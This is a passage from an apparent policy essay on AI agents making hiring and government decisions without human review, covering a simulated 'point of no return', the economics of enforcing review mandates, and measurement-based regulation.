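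Sahoo expects similar pressure to make governments bypass human judgement. In Sahoo's simulation, the point of no return comes after 15–20 years. Ways of contesting AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems delay it to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they are not a forecast, but the simulation illustrates how procedures that need skilled people can fail once those people have gone.

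A familiar solution to the employers' problem is to require all of them to have a person review rejections, so that none loses business to a competitor that doesn't. But the rule works only if breaking it is risky. With a fine of £500,000 and a 2% chance of discovery each year, an employer that broke the rule would gain £49,600 a year and expect to pay £10,000 in fines. If inspectors could reliably check one employer in eight each year, the expected fine would rise to £62,500 and most employers would do better to comply. The inspectors would need records of which decisions agents made and whether anyone reviewed them.

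Measurement also helps legislators decide where a rule is worth its cost. If samples showed that recruiters still reviewed nearly all rejections for nursing jobs but almost none for warehouse jobs, a government could regulate warehouses first. Without such figures, it would have to regulate every employer or guess. Measurement therefore answers part of Ananny and Crawford's objection, because it lets people who already have some power use that power more precisely. It doesn't help where nobody has the power to act, or where those who have it prefer not to.

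Legislators could make inaction harder by deciding on the response in advance, as exchanges do with trading pauses. A law could require employers in an industry to have a person read a fixed share of job applications if surveys show that agents made more than half of the industry's rejections without human review for two years running. Employers might label agents' unreviewed decisions as reviewed, so inspectors would have to check a random sample.
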